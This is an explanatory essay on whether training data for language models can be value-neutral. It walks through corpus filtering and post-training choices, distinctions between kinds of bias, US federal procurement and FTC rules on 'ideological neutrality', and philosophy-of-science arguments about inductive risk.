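# Can Training Data for Language Models Be Value-Neutral?

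## How training data is made and what "value-neutral" could mean

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a sentence, it assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) point out in *Language Models* that this idea is decades old. The program learns its probabilities from a large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Post-training, which uses example answers, ratings or written principles, then shapes how the model responds to users. "Training data" covers the material for both stages.

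Training data influences what a model will produce about politics, religion and morals, so some engineers, regulators and users want it to favour no values. Others reply that this makes no sense, because people have to choose the text. The two sides may mean different things by "neutral" and have different choices in mind. This section starts with the choices because they are easier to describe.

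### From a web page to a corpus

The example in this section is a post on a personal website, mostly in English with some passages in Spanish, that argues for compulsory voting. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) documents every stage in the making of the Allen Institute for AI's open model of the same name. Most of the steps described below come from that paper, and other developers do some of them differently.

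The post can enter the corpus only if a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, has visited it. Olmo 3 starts from 104 snapshots of the web by Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, which hold 252.6 billion documents. Somebody has to decide which sites a crawler visits and whether a site's owner may refuse. Owners state refusals in a file called robots.txt. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss multilingual model, describes how the team applied the refusals in force in January 2025 even to pages saved as far back as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens (words or pieces of words) and 4% of the tokens in other languages. Where a site had no robots.txt file available, the team treated its text as usable.

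A saved page contains the argument about voting along with menus, advertisements and layout code. An extraction program keeps whatever it identifies as the main text. Ettinger and colleagues use one called Resiliparse, while *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) prefers Trafilatura on the grounds that it removes more of the menus. The program determines where the document begins and ends, for example whether readers' comments under the post belong to it.

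Next, Ettinger and colleagues drop pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then use crude rules to drop pages that are very short or very long, repeat themselves, or consist largely of symbols. A classifier then scores each page for how likely it is to be English, and the Spanish passages in the voting post affect its score. Rules and classifiers that decide which documents stay are called filters, and the cutoff score for keeping a document is the filter's threshold. *CuraWeb* (2026) keeps pages that score above 0.5, while the English corpus FineWeb, whose method *FineWeb2* (2025) describes, requires 0.65. If the voting post scores 0.6, CuraWeb keeps it and FineWeb removes it. Neither threshold is a mistake, because a lower one lets in more mixed and mislabelled pages and a higher one loses more English. For Olmo 3, the blocklist, crude rules and language filter together remove 84.6%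 of all documents and leave 38.8 billion.

Most of these are copies. Deleting exact duplicates reduces the Olmo 3 collection to 12.8 billion documents. Ettinger and colleagues then look for near-duplicates, keep the most recently crawled page in each group, and cut long passages that recur across pages, such as footers, which leaves 9.7 billion. Developers choose how similar two documents must be to count as duplicates. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) sets the threshold at sharing more than 90% of their runs of twenty tokens. A larger decision is whether a page's popularity should count. If fifty sites reprinted the voting post, deduplication removes forty-nine copies, and the post then counts as much as one that nobody reprinted. Ettinger and colleagues knowingly discard this information, citing evidence that frequent copying is a weak sign of quality, and later reintroduce repetition on other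 grounds.

A quality filter learns to recognize quality from examples that somebody picked. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used collections of answered questions and chat conversations as the good examples, including ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations from a Reddit forum. The bad examples were a sample of general web text, so a page scores well if it resembles an explanation or a helpful reply more than it resembles the ordinary web. They also sorted pages into 24 topics and ranked quality within each topic, so the voting post is ranked against other pages about politics and not against chemistry notes. *The Common Pile v0.1* acknowledges that quality depends on how it is defined, referring to high-quality text "under some notion of quality". *JoyAI-LLM Flash* uses a combined score for factual accuracy, coherence, density of information, grammar, depth, safety and a few other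 things.

Some developers also filter for toxicity. The Apertus team trained classifiers on texts already marked for bias about race, gender, religion or ability, and for violence and abuse, counting a text with any of these marks as toxic. The team then removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each of nine languages. Because this share is fixed, a language with mostly polite web pages loses the same proportion as one with mostly rude pages. Finding out how often such a filter errs, and on whose writing, requires counting its errors.

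The surviving text still needs weights, which fix how much of each source and topic the model will see. *OPEN-1B* (2026) takes the simple course and gives each source a share in proportion to its size, although the sources had already passed through other people's filters. Ettinger and colleagues search for the weights instead:

1. They train many very small models, each on a different mixture, and measure how much probability each model gives to the right answers on a set of test tasks.
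2. For each task they fit a formula that predicts this score from the mixture weights.
3. They look for the mixture with the best predicted average over all tasks, with a limit on how often any text may repeat.

For web pages, the new mixture gives much more weight to science, mathematics and software. A larger trial model did better on average with this mixture than with the topics in their natural proportions, though it did worse on 13 of 54 tasks. The mixture depends on the tasks used to choose it. When Ettinger and colleagues swapped in tests that emphasised mathematics, code or question answering, the procedure produced a mixture suited to that emphasis. Quality rank is used again at this stage. In one of their illustrations, the bottom 40% of a topic is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. About 3.15 billion web documents reach the final Olmo 3 mixture, roughly one in eighty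 of those in the crawl.

### From a corpus to answers

A model trained on the corpus can continue a text. Post-training, which no longer uses the voting post, teaches it to answer questions. At this stage, developers decide how the model should respond when a user asks whether voting should be compulsory.

Developers can train a language model by showing it example answers. The Apertus team used about four million, and had to choose the subjects, the languages and the sources of the model replies. Developers can also use preference data, which records which of two or more answers a rater judged better. They commonly use these records to train a reward model, a program that predicts how raters would score a new answer. The Apertus team used a reward model that other developers had trained on 26 million comparisons, and applied it to questions the team considered uncontroversial.

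A classifier separated out the questions whose answers depend on a person's ideological commitments. For these, another language model scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how well it followed the Swiss AI Charter, eleven articles of written principles that draw on Swiss constitutional values, including neutrality. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives written principles a larger role. Claude uses the company's published constitution to generate training conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic trains later models on the results. People have to write the principles and decide what happens when two of them conflict.

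### Three things that people call bias

People who object to such choices usually say that the data is biased. Hagendorff and Fabi (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, complain that the word has become ambiguous. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use it for any deviation from a standard, so whether something is biased depends on the standard. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, describe bias as a broken symmetry instead, but draw a similar practical lesson, that anyone who alleges bias should name the standard and say why departing from it is bad. For training data, three meanings of bias need to be distinguished.

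A sample is biased if it doesn't accurately represent its target population. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car trained only on the streets of Pittsburgh. Its data may be a perfect sample of driving in Pittsburgh but a poor sample of driving in the United States, so we can't say whether the sample is biased until someone specifies the target population.

Inductive bias, by contrast, is the set of assumptions that any learner needs to go beyond the cases it has seen. Serrano and colleagues remark that "runs for a long time" is less obviously praise for a film than for a battery-operated toothbrush. A program trained only on film reviews, where the phrase is a complaint, could learn that it is a complaint everywhere or that it is a complaint about films. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the same data fit more than one general conclusion. Something besides the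 data has to decide between the conclusions, and as Hagendorff and Fabi explain, a learner with no prior assumptions could not generalise at all. Nobody should want to remove this kind of bias, because a model could not work without it.

The public more often complains about unfair or partisan slant, where a model treats groups or opinions differently without good reason. Sometimes there is a good reason. Waters and Honenberger give cases in which users want different treatment because the difference between the groups is relevant to the task.

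Correcting one of these biases can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Danks and London cite a figure of 7.8% for the share of women in aerospace engineering. Suppose a developer gathers 1,000 short biographies of aerospace engineers and finds that only 30 describe women. The developer can correct this sampling bias by replacing biographies until 78 describe women. A model trained on the corrected set will still tend to write "he" when a user asks for a story about an engineer. If it always picks the likelier word, it will write "he" every time, even though 7.8% of the biographies describe women. If the developer decides that this is unfair and raises the number to 500, the model's stories should be more balanced, but the sample will overstate women's share of the profession by about 42 percentage points. Danks and London defend some tradeoffs of this kind. They argue that in health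 care, developers might deliberately train on statistically biased data so that the system meets a moral standard that present conditions do not.

### Epistemic and non-epistemic values

The word "value" in "value-neutral" is also ambiguous. Philosophers of science distinguish epistemic values from non-epistemic ones. Epistemic values, such as accuracy and consistency, bear on getting at the truth. Non-epistemic values are moral, political, social or practical, such as avoiding harm or saving money. According to the value-free ideal, a much disputed view, only epistemic values should decide which conclusions scientists accept. A person who asks for value-neutral data presumably objects to non-epistemic values, not to accuracy.

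Some steps in making a corpus clearly reflect values and do nothing for accuracy. For example, developers honour a site owner's refusal out of respect for consent or the law. The Apertus team measured the effect of a similar rule, which excluded example answers without a permissive licence. In one comparison, the score on a strictly marked test of general knowledge fell from 0.513 to 0.253, while the score on a test of truthfulness rose slightly, from 0.486 to 0.518. The team accepted the loss as part of responsible development.

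Many other steps serve both kinds of value. *The Common Pile v0.1* gives two reasons for removing duplicates: repeated text makes a model worse at language and more likely to memorise its training data. Ettinger and colleagues add that removing duplicates makes training more efficient, which saves money. Every filter also keeps some text it should remove and removes some it should keep, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide which error is worse. Philosophers discuss this problem as inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

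A claim that a corpus is accurate must also specify what it is accurate about. A corpus can accurately represent what people write, or it can help a model be accurate about the world, and these goals differ whenever many people write something false.

### A corpus that is 90% on one side

Political philosophers who ask whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life have had to specify whether they mean neutral in its aims, effects or reasons. The same distinction works for data. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 pages on compulsory voting, with 900 opposing it and 100, including the post, supporting it. One developer keeps these proportions in the corpus, while another gives each side 50% by discarding most of the opposing pages or repeating the supporting ones.

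Neutrality of aim requires that nobody makes a choice about the data in order to favour a contested view. Either policy can meet or fail this requirement, depending on the motive. Someone might copy because it is less work, or balance to give both sides a hearing. But an opponent of compulsory voting might copy to keep their side's 90% share, and a supporter might balance to raise their side's share by 40 points. Each policy produces the same files whatever the motive, so nobody can verify this kind of neutrality by inspecting a corpus.

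Copying does badly on neutrality of effect, which requires that the choices leave contested views equally well placed in the trained model. A model that has learned the proportions of its corpus will take the majority's side in about nine of ten continuations. Balancing brings the model closer to an even split but does not guarantee one, and only tests on the finished model can show whether it was achieved, because the opposing pages may be better written, text on related subjects may lean one way, and post-training may change the result.

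A developer who claims neutrality of reasons must be able to justify every choice by epistemic values alone. Copying is easier to justify this way than balancing if the purpose is to describe how people write. Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, reports a similar argument by Yoav Goldberg that for some uses a model should reflect language as people really use it, and Rogers grants the point. The case for copying is much weaker if the purpose is to answer questions about voting, because the number of pages on one side is poor evidence that the side is right. Balancing is usually justified by fairness, which is a non-epistemic value. However, models learn rare things badly, which is an epistemic reason to show them more of a rare opinion. Rogers cites a study in which a model learned English irregular verbs within 10 million tokens but still handled some rarer sentence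 patterns poorly after 30 billion. This justifies supplying enough examples of a rare opinion, but not a 50% share in particular.

Representativeness is the property people most often offer as neutrality, but the two are different. Data are representative when they match a named population of texts or people in stated respects. The copied corpus matches the crawl, but whether it matches anything else depends on who writes web pages. Rogers observes that the corpus behind GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, consisted of articles shared on Reddit, so it was a fair sample of Reddit users' outlook but a poor one of the general population's. If a survey found voters evenly divided over compulsory voting, the balanced corpus would represent the voters and the copied one would not. The 90% figure also depends on whether duplicates are counted. If the 900 opposing pages are 180 articles that each appeared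 on five sites, removing duplicates leaves 180 against 100, and the "natural" share is 64%.

So a developer who copies the crawl can claim to represent it, and perhaps to have purely epistemic reasons, but cannot claim neutrality of effect. A developer who balances the data comes closer to neutrality of effect but gives up the other two claims. Balancing also assumes that the question is open and has two sides, so few people would balance a corpus on the shape of the Earth. Deciding which questions are open is hard. When the Apertus team had volunteers label how ideologically controversial prompts were, the volunteers were unanimous on 52% of them.

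People take four positions on the demand for neutrality. Defenders of neutral data think developers can and should let a corpus reflect language as people use it, without favouring any view. Others, including Rogers, argue that no data is neutral, because even using whatever text is available is a choice about whom the model will represent. A third group seeks approximate neutrality in outputs. They ask only that the finished model treat contested views as evenly as tests can establish, whatever went into the corpus. Advocates of openly chosen values want developers to state the values they intend to teach and deliberately train the model on them. Anthropic's constitution and the Swiss charter are working examples of this approach.

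## The case for neutral training data

People who want neutral training data are holding developers to a standard that many already expect scientists and national statistics offices to meet. The value-free ideal has always allowed scientists to have moral and political values. A researcher may study malaria because it kills children, and may refuse to run a cruel experiment. But wanting a drug to work does not entitle her to leave out the patients who got worse. Similarly, a developer may collect more medical text because health matters, respect a site owner's refusal to share text, and stop collecting when the money runs out. But the developer may not drop a sound study, or a post in favour of compulsory voting, because its conclusion is unwelcome.

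Defenders of neutral training data can accept that people have to choose the text. They object to one kind of reason for choosing it. They want every choice to have a neutral aim, but they require neutral reasons only for choices that affect what the model will present as true.

### Why people want it

One argument for neutral training data is that people who disagree could trust the same model. Suppose a trade union and an employers' association both ask a model to summarise the research on whether minimum wages cost jobs. If the developer has filtered out studies that found large job losses, the employers have no reason to accept the summary. The union gains little, because it can't use the summary to persuade anyone who knows about the filter. Anyone who learns about the filter also has reason to doubt the model on other subjects, such as taxes or vaccines. They can't easily check for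 similar filtering, since a corpus is far too large to read and few developers publish theirs.

Another reason for neutral training data is that it respects users' autonomy. Readers know that a newspaper editorial is an argument and can allow for that, but a user who asks for the main considerations about compulsory voting, and receives four against and one in favour, may assume the list reflects the balance of the debate. Max Weber raised a related objection in his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, arguing that professors should keep politics out of the lecture room because students had to attend and could not answer back. Users can argue with a chatbot, but they can't object to the removal of a document from its training data if they don't know it is missing.

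Developers also have no mandate to settle moral disputes. Citizens can elect a parliament to decide whether voting should be compulsory, and remove it if they dislike the result, but they cannot remove the employees of an AI company. Even if the employees are right about compulsory voting, nobody gave them the authority to settle the question for several hundred million users. The same argument applies to government officials if they tell developers which opinions are correct.

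These reasons don't all support the same rule. A developer who announced a slant would answer much of the complaint about autonomy, because users could allow for the slant or go elsewhere. But the announcement would do little to restore trust, since the employers' association still could not rely on the summary. This difference matters for the American rules below, which rely heavily on disclosure.

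### Data as a mirror

Some engineers reach a similar conclusion from the purpose of pretraining, which is to teach a model to predict the text that people write. By that standard, the best corpus is the one that most resembles what people have written, including the propaganda, the slurs and the bad arguments. This extends Yoav Goldberg's argument for reflecting real usage. The engineers would add values afterwards, and only for those who ask, such as a school that wants a tutor to avoid swearing. Philosophers who defend the value-free ideal likewise propose that scientists leave value judgments to the people who use their results.

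Training on unfiltered text has practical advantages. A moderator needs a model that recognises a racist code word, and a historian may need a summary of fascist pamphlets from the 1930s. A model trained without such text will do both jobs badly. Mistakes are also easier to undo if developers introduce values late in development instead of filtering the data. A company can rewrite an instruction to its chatbot in an afternoon, but it must train the model again to restore the influence of a deleted document. Written instructions are also easier to dispute than a filter, whose effect is spread over billions of separate decisions.

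If a training corpus keeps the proportions of a crawl with 900 pages against compulsory voting and 100 in favour, the resulting model will usually produce text opposing the policy. An engineer can reply that most essays on the subject oppose it too, and that a user who wants the case in favour can ask for it. This only works if the corpus has enough supporting pages for the model to produce a good case, which may be far fewer than 900. An opinion with only three pages would not meet this condition, because three pages are too few to learn from.

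The argument that training data should mirror its sources is weaker for a finished assistant than for a pretraining corpus. Many users ask a question without requesting any point of view, and somebody has to decide what the assistant does then. Mirroring also reproduces popular mistakes. If 900 of 1,000 pages about the Great Wall of China claim that it is visible from the Moon, a model trained to mirror them learns to repeat the claim, while anyone who holds the value-free ideal wants the model to give the answer that the evidence supports. The two versions of the case for neutrality therefore conflict on popular errors, and lawmakers who require neutrality have to choose between them.

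### Neutrality as a condition of sale

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

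The order cites three incidents. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them, which the order attributes to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy. A second did not fulfill requests for images celebrating the achievements of white people but fulfilled such requests for other races. A third produced the answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order applies only to government purchases, and the White House adds that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market.

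The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. Its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gives them instructions for applying the order. The memorandum keeps both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It took effect in December 2025 and lapses after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

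Both texts contain the sentence that matters most for training data. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to" the user. Because of the word "intentionally", whether a developer breaks this rule depends on their aim. A developer who copies the crawl because it is easy complies, even though the model will lean against compulsory voting, but deleting opposing pages to promote compulsory voting breaks the rule even if the resulting model is more even-handed. The rule is less clear for a developer who balances the pages out of fairness, because fairness between two opinions is not partisan but still involves judging that the question is open.

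The exception lets a user have a one-sided speech on request, which respects the user's autonomy. It also lets a developer build in judgments that nobody requested, provided that users can readily find out about them. The White House told OMB to let vendors meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as evaluations, specifications or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). A company that publishes the values it trains on, as Anthropic does with its constitution, therefore has a good claim to comply. On this reading, the order permits openly chosen values, although its supporters present it as a ban on ideology in AI. It is unclear how far it permits them, because a separate sentence requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and has no exception. An agency that wanted to buy an openly partisan model could cite the exception,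 but the other sentence could be read to prohibit the purchase.

Unlike the rule on neutrality, the rule on truth-seeking does not mention intention, so a model can fall short of it through unintentional errors. A developer whose training data merely mirrors the web, including its 900 pages about the Great Wall, would follow the neutrality rule but might still break the truth-seeking rule.

### What the agencies ask about training

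OMB requires every vendor to supply an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report violations, and a "card" describing the model, the system or the data. Cards often summarise the training process, but a vendor may supply a model card and no data card. Where an agency thinks it needs more, it may ask about pre-training and post-training. The memorandum suggests asking about:

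- anything the developer did that affects how factual the outputs are
- the kinds of output that safety filters block
- training that took place outside the United States
- changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one

No item on the list directly covers which documents a filter removed, although an agency could request that information under the first item. OMB also doesn't assume that a model is accurate if developers leave it alone, since it asks what they did to make the outputs factual.

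OMB suggests looking for slant in test results, for example on pairs of prompts about political topics. These results can show that a model's answers are slanted, but the rule concerns whether the slant was intended. If a model writes a better speech for one party than for the other, the cause may be an instruction from its developer or the mix of web pages in its training data. The agency would need other evidence, such as internal messages, to show that anyone intended the difference.

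Individual agencies can ask for more. The Department of Energy's letter of the same title (2026) instructs its contracting officers to request a description of the data's origins and a plan for testing and reducing bias. The letter defines bias as "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes", a definition based on effects. A vendor with no partisan intent could therefore satisfy the principle of ideological neutrality and still have to correct such bias.

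### The clause that lost its ban

The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for much of the government, tried to turn the principles into a standard contract term. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March. It again named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as a dogma and repeated the ban on intentionally encoded judgments, but omitted the exception for judgments that users had prompted or could readily find. Read literally, the draft would not have protected a vendor that had published its values in full. It also let the government run its own tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content", without showing the vendor the questions or methods.

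In June the GSA removed the reference to diversity and added detail about training. The new draft forbade contractors to intentionally embed ideological judgments through methods such as "training data selection", fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and system prompts, according to a summary by the law firm Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). No other version of these rules addressed the choice of training text so directly. Under this draft, a contractor that removed pages to help one side of the argument about voting would have broken its contract even if it never instructed the model on the subject.

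Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that criticised the June draft, including its unbiased AI principles, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The GSA then issued a new version as a class deviation, a departure from its regulations that it can use at once, effective 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the new version had mostly dropped the ban on ideological judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model that puts accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first. They must also report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias in the outputs. The government keeps its right to test for unsolicited ideological content.

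The new clause treats accuracy as something developers have to train for, whereas the earlier version treated it as what remains once ideology is removed. The law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that formal rulemaking is still to come, so the clause may change again. OMB's memorandum remains in place, so agencies still have to write both principles into their contracts, even though the GSA's clause now contains little beyond the first.

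### Neutrality as a promise to consumers

A proposal by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, would apply beyond government purchases. Trump had directed the agency to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. In July 2026, the FTC published its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* for comment. The comment period closed on 31 July, and the agency appears not to have issued a final version.

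The FTC bases its argument on the law against deceptive business practices. Companies market AI systems as useful for many tasks, and a customer who asks for information reasonably expects the system to try to get it right. A company that distorts outputs for undisclosed ideological purposes could therefore be deceiving its customers, as the FTC (2026) explained in announcing the proposal. The law firm Steptoe, in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, lists the motives the agency has in mind, including public pressure over sensitive topics and a developer's own policy preferences. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) notes that the agency excludes "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce because of technical limits.

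The FTC accepts that users may want something other than accuracy, such as a comic story, as IAPP's *A view from DC* points out. A company may also pursue other aims if it discloses them. The disclosure would have to be clear, conspicuous and repeated, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026). Like the executive order, the proposal combines neutrality of aim with an exception for disclosure. It does not prescribe any training data, so a company could train on whatever it liked, provided that customers knew what the company was trying to achieve.

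The consumer protection argument is a version of the argument from trust. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, notes that people now rely on AI systems for financial, legal and medical questions. If a system has a hidden purpose, the resulting bad advice harms the customer.

Of all these rules, the FTC's comes closest to assuming that an unsteered model is accurate, because a developer can only suppress accuracy that the model has or would otherwise have had. The law firm ZwillGen objects that accuracy and neutrality "are not baseline factory settings", because models have them only as far as developers work to produce them. The objection is right about how models are made, since a model that has only been pretrained would probably repeat the popular error about the Great Wall.

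The FTC can accept this point and still defend most of its case. A watchmaker has to work hard to make a watch keep time, and can still set it an hour wrong on purpose. But we can call the watch wrong only because there is a correct time. ZwillGen also objects that the proposal's test, whether a company deliberately designed a system to give worse outputs for the sake of another aim, presupposes an external standard for the best output. There is such a standard for who signed the Declaration of Independence, but not for whether voting should be compulsory, where an answer can be worse by one person's values and better by another's.

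A related dispute concerns state laws against discrimination. The FTC cites Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which in the agency's view pushes companies to alter outputs to avoid unequal effects on different groups. The agency holds that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, rejects the idea that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. Examples support both sides. If a model trained mostly on men's medical records often misses heart attacks in women, adding women's records should make it fairer and more accurate. But raising women's share of the aerospace engineers' biographies to half makes that sample less accurate about the profession. Whether a correction reduces accuracy depends on the case, which is a reason to doubt any general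 presumption in either direction.

### Who decides what counts as ideology

Neither the executive order nor the memorandum defines "partisan", "ideological" or "dogma". This is a commercial problem for vendors, who can lose a contract over a breach. ACT (2026), a software trade association, asked the GSA to disclose how it would judge models against the principles. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents government contractors, added that its members cannot guarantee the neutrality of models they do not own. OMB had partly anticipated this second concern by telling agencies to expect less information from resellers than from developers.

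The best reply to the complaint about definitions is that courts routinely apply vague words. Nobody can define "reasonable" in advance, but courts give it a meaning by starting from clear cases. An instruction to change the race of Vikings is a clear case, and the instruction is evidence of what its writer intended. This approach works well for instructions but less well for the choice of data. A filter that engineers built to remove abuse might remove more posts by one party's supporters than by the other's. The engineers may have had no partisan purpose, but a critic will answer that their idea of abuse was ideological. The word "intentionally" does not resolve that disagreement. A vendor also cannot settle it beforehand by running the government's tests if the government keeps them secret, as the March draft allowed.

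A second objection, shared by groups that often disagree, is that officials would become judges of truth. Free-market institutes such as Cato and R Street (2026) filed comments on the FTC's proposal, as did civil liberties organisations such as EPIC (2026) and the ACLU (2026), which treats the proposal as a First Amendment free speech issue. Cato warns that the agency could punish a company for holding a different view of what is true or objective. In a joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) also object to the government acting as arbiter, and argue that accuracy is not a coherent property of a whole model. For example, a model may be reliable on chemistry but unreliable on local history.

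A government can reasonably require neutral training data in the models it buys, because every customer decides what to buy. A ministry that orders an encyclopaedia without editorials censors nobody, and the publisher can sell a different edition to everyone else. This argument is weaker if a vendor cannot afford to maintain two models, because the public then also gets the model built to the government's preferences.

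The FTC cannot use that answer, since it regulates what companies sell to the public. It can reply that it would judge whether companies keep their promises, not whether their chatbots' answers are true. If a company advertised that its chatbot never favours a party but secretly instructed it to favour one, the agency could show deception without deciding which party is right. Several critics doubt that companies have made such promises. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, points out that the FTC must prove a material misrepresentation or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable customers. Sayyed (2026), writing for the think tank TechFreedom, argues that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are puffery, exaggeration that customers know not to take literally. The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major providers tell their customers and concluded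 that the agency may have no viable basis for enforcement. The reply therefore protects the FTC only in the few cases where a company has promised something specific. If the agency infers a general promise of objectivity from advertising, it must decide which answers are objective.

The executive order also faces the charge that it is partisan, because the only dogma it names, DEI, belongs to one side of American politics. The order lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts under DEI. Researchers study how far these exist and what they explain, so a government that classes them with dogma has prejudged questions that its own truth-seeking principle would leave to the evidence. Trump's remarks at the signing also support the charge. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying that Americans do not want "woke Marxist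 lunacy" in AI models.

Defenders can answer that "such as" introduces an example, that lawmakers often name the problem that prompted a law, and that falsified pictures of historical figures were a fault whatever one thinks of diversity policies. On this reading, the rule would also apply to a model that inserted nationalist slogans into its history lessons. The reading is fair, but it would be more convincing if the order had also named a doctrine from the other side. OMB and the GSA improved the wording by removing the named doctrine. Progressives and conservatives can both appeal to a rule against "ideological dogmas", as the argument from trust requires, but both still have to rely on whichever administration is in office to apply it evenly.

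## The case that no selection of data is neutral

The case for neutral training data requires keeping moral and practical reasons out of any choice that affects what the model presents as true. Opponents reply that nobody, however honest, can make such choices on epistemic grounds alone. If they are right, an engineer who never deletes a post for its opinion and complies with every clause in the American contracts has still made value judgments about the data.

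The opponents rely on two arguments from the philosophy of science, one from inductive risk and the other from underdetermination.

### A claim worth disputing

The case against neutral data can look stronger than it is, because it is easy to show that values have something to do with training data. Ward's *On Value-Laden Science* (2021) separates several things that people mean when they call a choice value-laden, and Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* (draft, December 2025) applies the distinctions to learning programs. Two of these meanings are that values helped to cause the choice and that the choice affects things people value. Ward argues that both claims are trivial wherever errors have practical consequences. A company builds a language model because it wants to make money or do good, so values are among the causes of every later decision about the corpus. The model affects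 its users, so every decision also affects something they care about. A defender of neutral data can accept both claims without changing position.

Ward's other meanings concern reasons. Neutrality of aim concerns motivating reasons, which are the ones a person acts on, and neutrality of reasons concerns justifying reasons, which are the ones that really support the act. In Ward's example, a politician votes for better health benefits for the elderly because he expects his nursing home company to profit, but he can justify the vote by pointing to real gaps in care. Similarly, an engineer who cares only about a bonus might still have a purely epistemic justification for every data filter. Opponents of neutrality of reasons therefore have to show that no justification for a filter is complete without non-epistemic values.

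In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Rudner first rejected three arguments that science involves value judgments, because he thought them too weak. Two were that having a science at all reflects a value judgment and that scientists choose their problems by their values. But decisions to have a science or to study malaria come before the research starts. The third was that scientists are human and bring their preferences to work, but a scientist whose preferences distort a result has done the job badly. The argument that training data cannot be neutral because engineers have political opinions is equally weak.

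### The argument from inductive risk

C. West Churchman gave an early version of a better argument in *Theory of Experimental Inference* (1948). Rudner, who credits Churchman among others, put it in the form that philosophers still discuss:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one may be wrong.
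3. The scientist therefore has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So making value judgments is part of a scientist's job.

Rudner compares testing a drug for a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with testing a batch of belt buckles for defects. We should demand much more certainty about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone. Statisticians also decide how much certainty to demand whenever they choose a significance level. At the usual 5% level, a test will give a false positive about one time in twenty when there is no effect, and nothing in statistics makes 5% the right level.

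Rudner's argument depends most on the fourth premise. He claims that the scientific method requires a judgment whether or not anyone notices making it. He leaves the question of whether scientists consciously weigh moral consequences to psychologists and sociologists. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the problem that way.

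One objection to the first premise is that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey disagreed, and the case for leaving value judgments to users depends on his being right. But whoever runs a filter cannot only report a probability, because they have to include or exclude each document.

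Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, extended the argument to earlier stages of research, where scientists choose methods and describe their data. She concluded that scientists need non-epistemic values wherever they ought to consider the non-epistemic consequences of error. Her examples come from research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. MSUToday reports that Douglas kept finding papers in which scientists justified their choices by the danger of regulating too much or too little. Suppose a pathologist sees a doubtful spot on a slide of a rat's liver. Calling it a tumour makes the chemical being tested look more dangerous than calling it healthy tissue would. The statistician who later analyses the results receives a number that already reflects that decision. A language model likewise learns from a corpus after a filter has kept or removed the doubtful cases.

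*The scope of inductive risk* (Magnus 2021) explains that Douglas, in her later book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), distinguishes two roles for values. Values play a direct role when a scientist believes a claim because the world would be better if it were true, and an indirect role when they help decide how much evidence is enough. Douglas forbids the direct role in deciding what to believe and holds that the indirect role is unavoidable. For example, values play a direct role when an engineer deletes posts against compulsory voting because they think the country would benefit from compulsory voting, and an indirect role when the engineer decides how sure a filter should be that a post is spam before deleting it.

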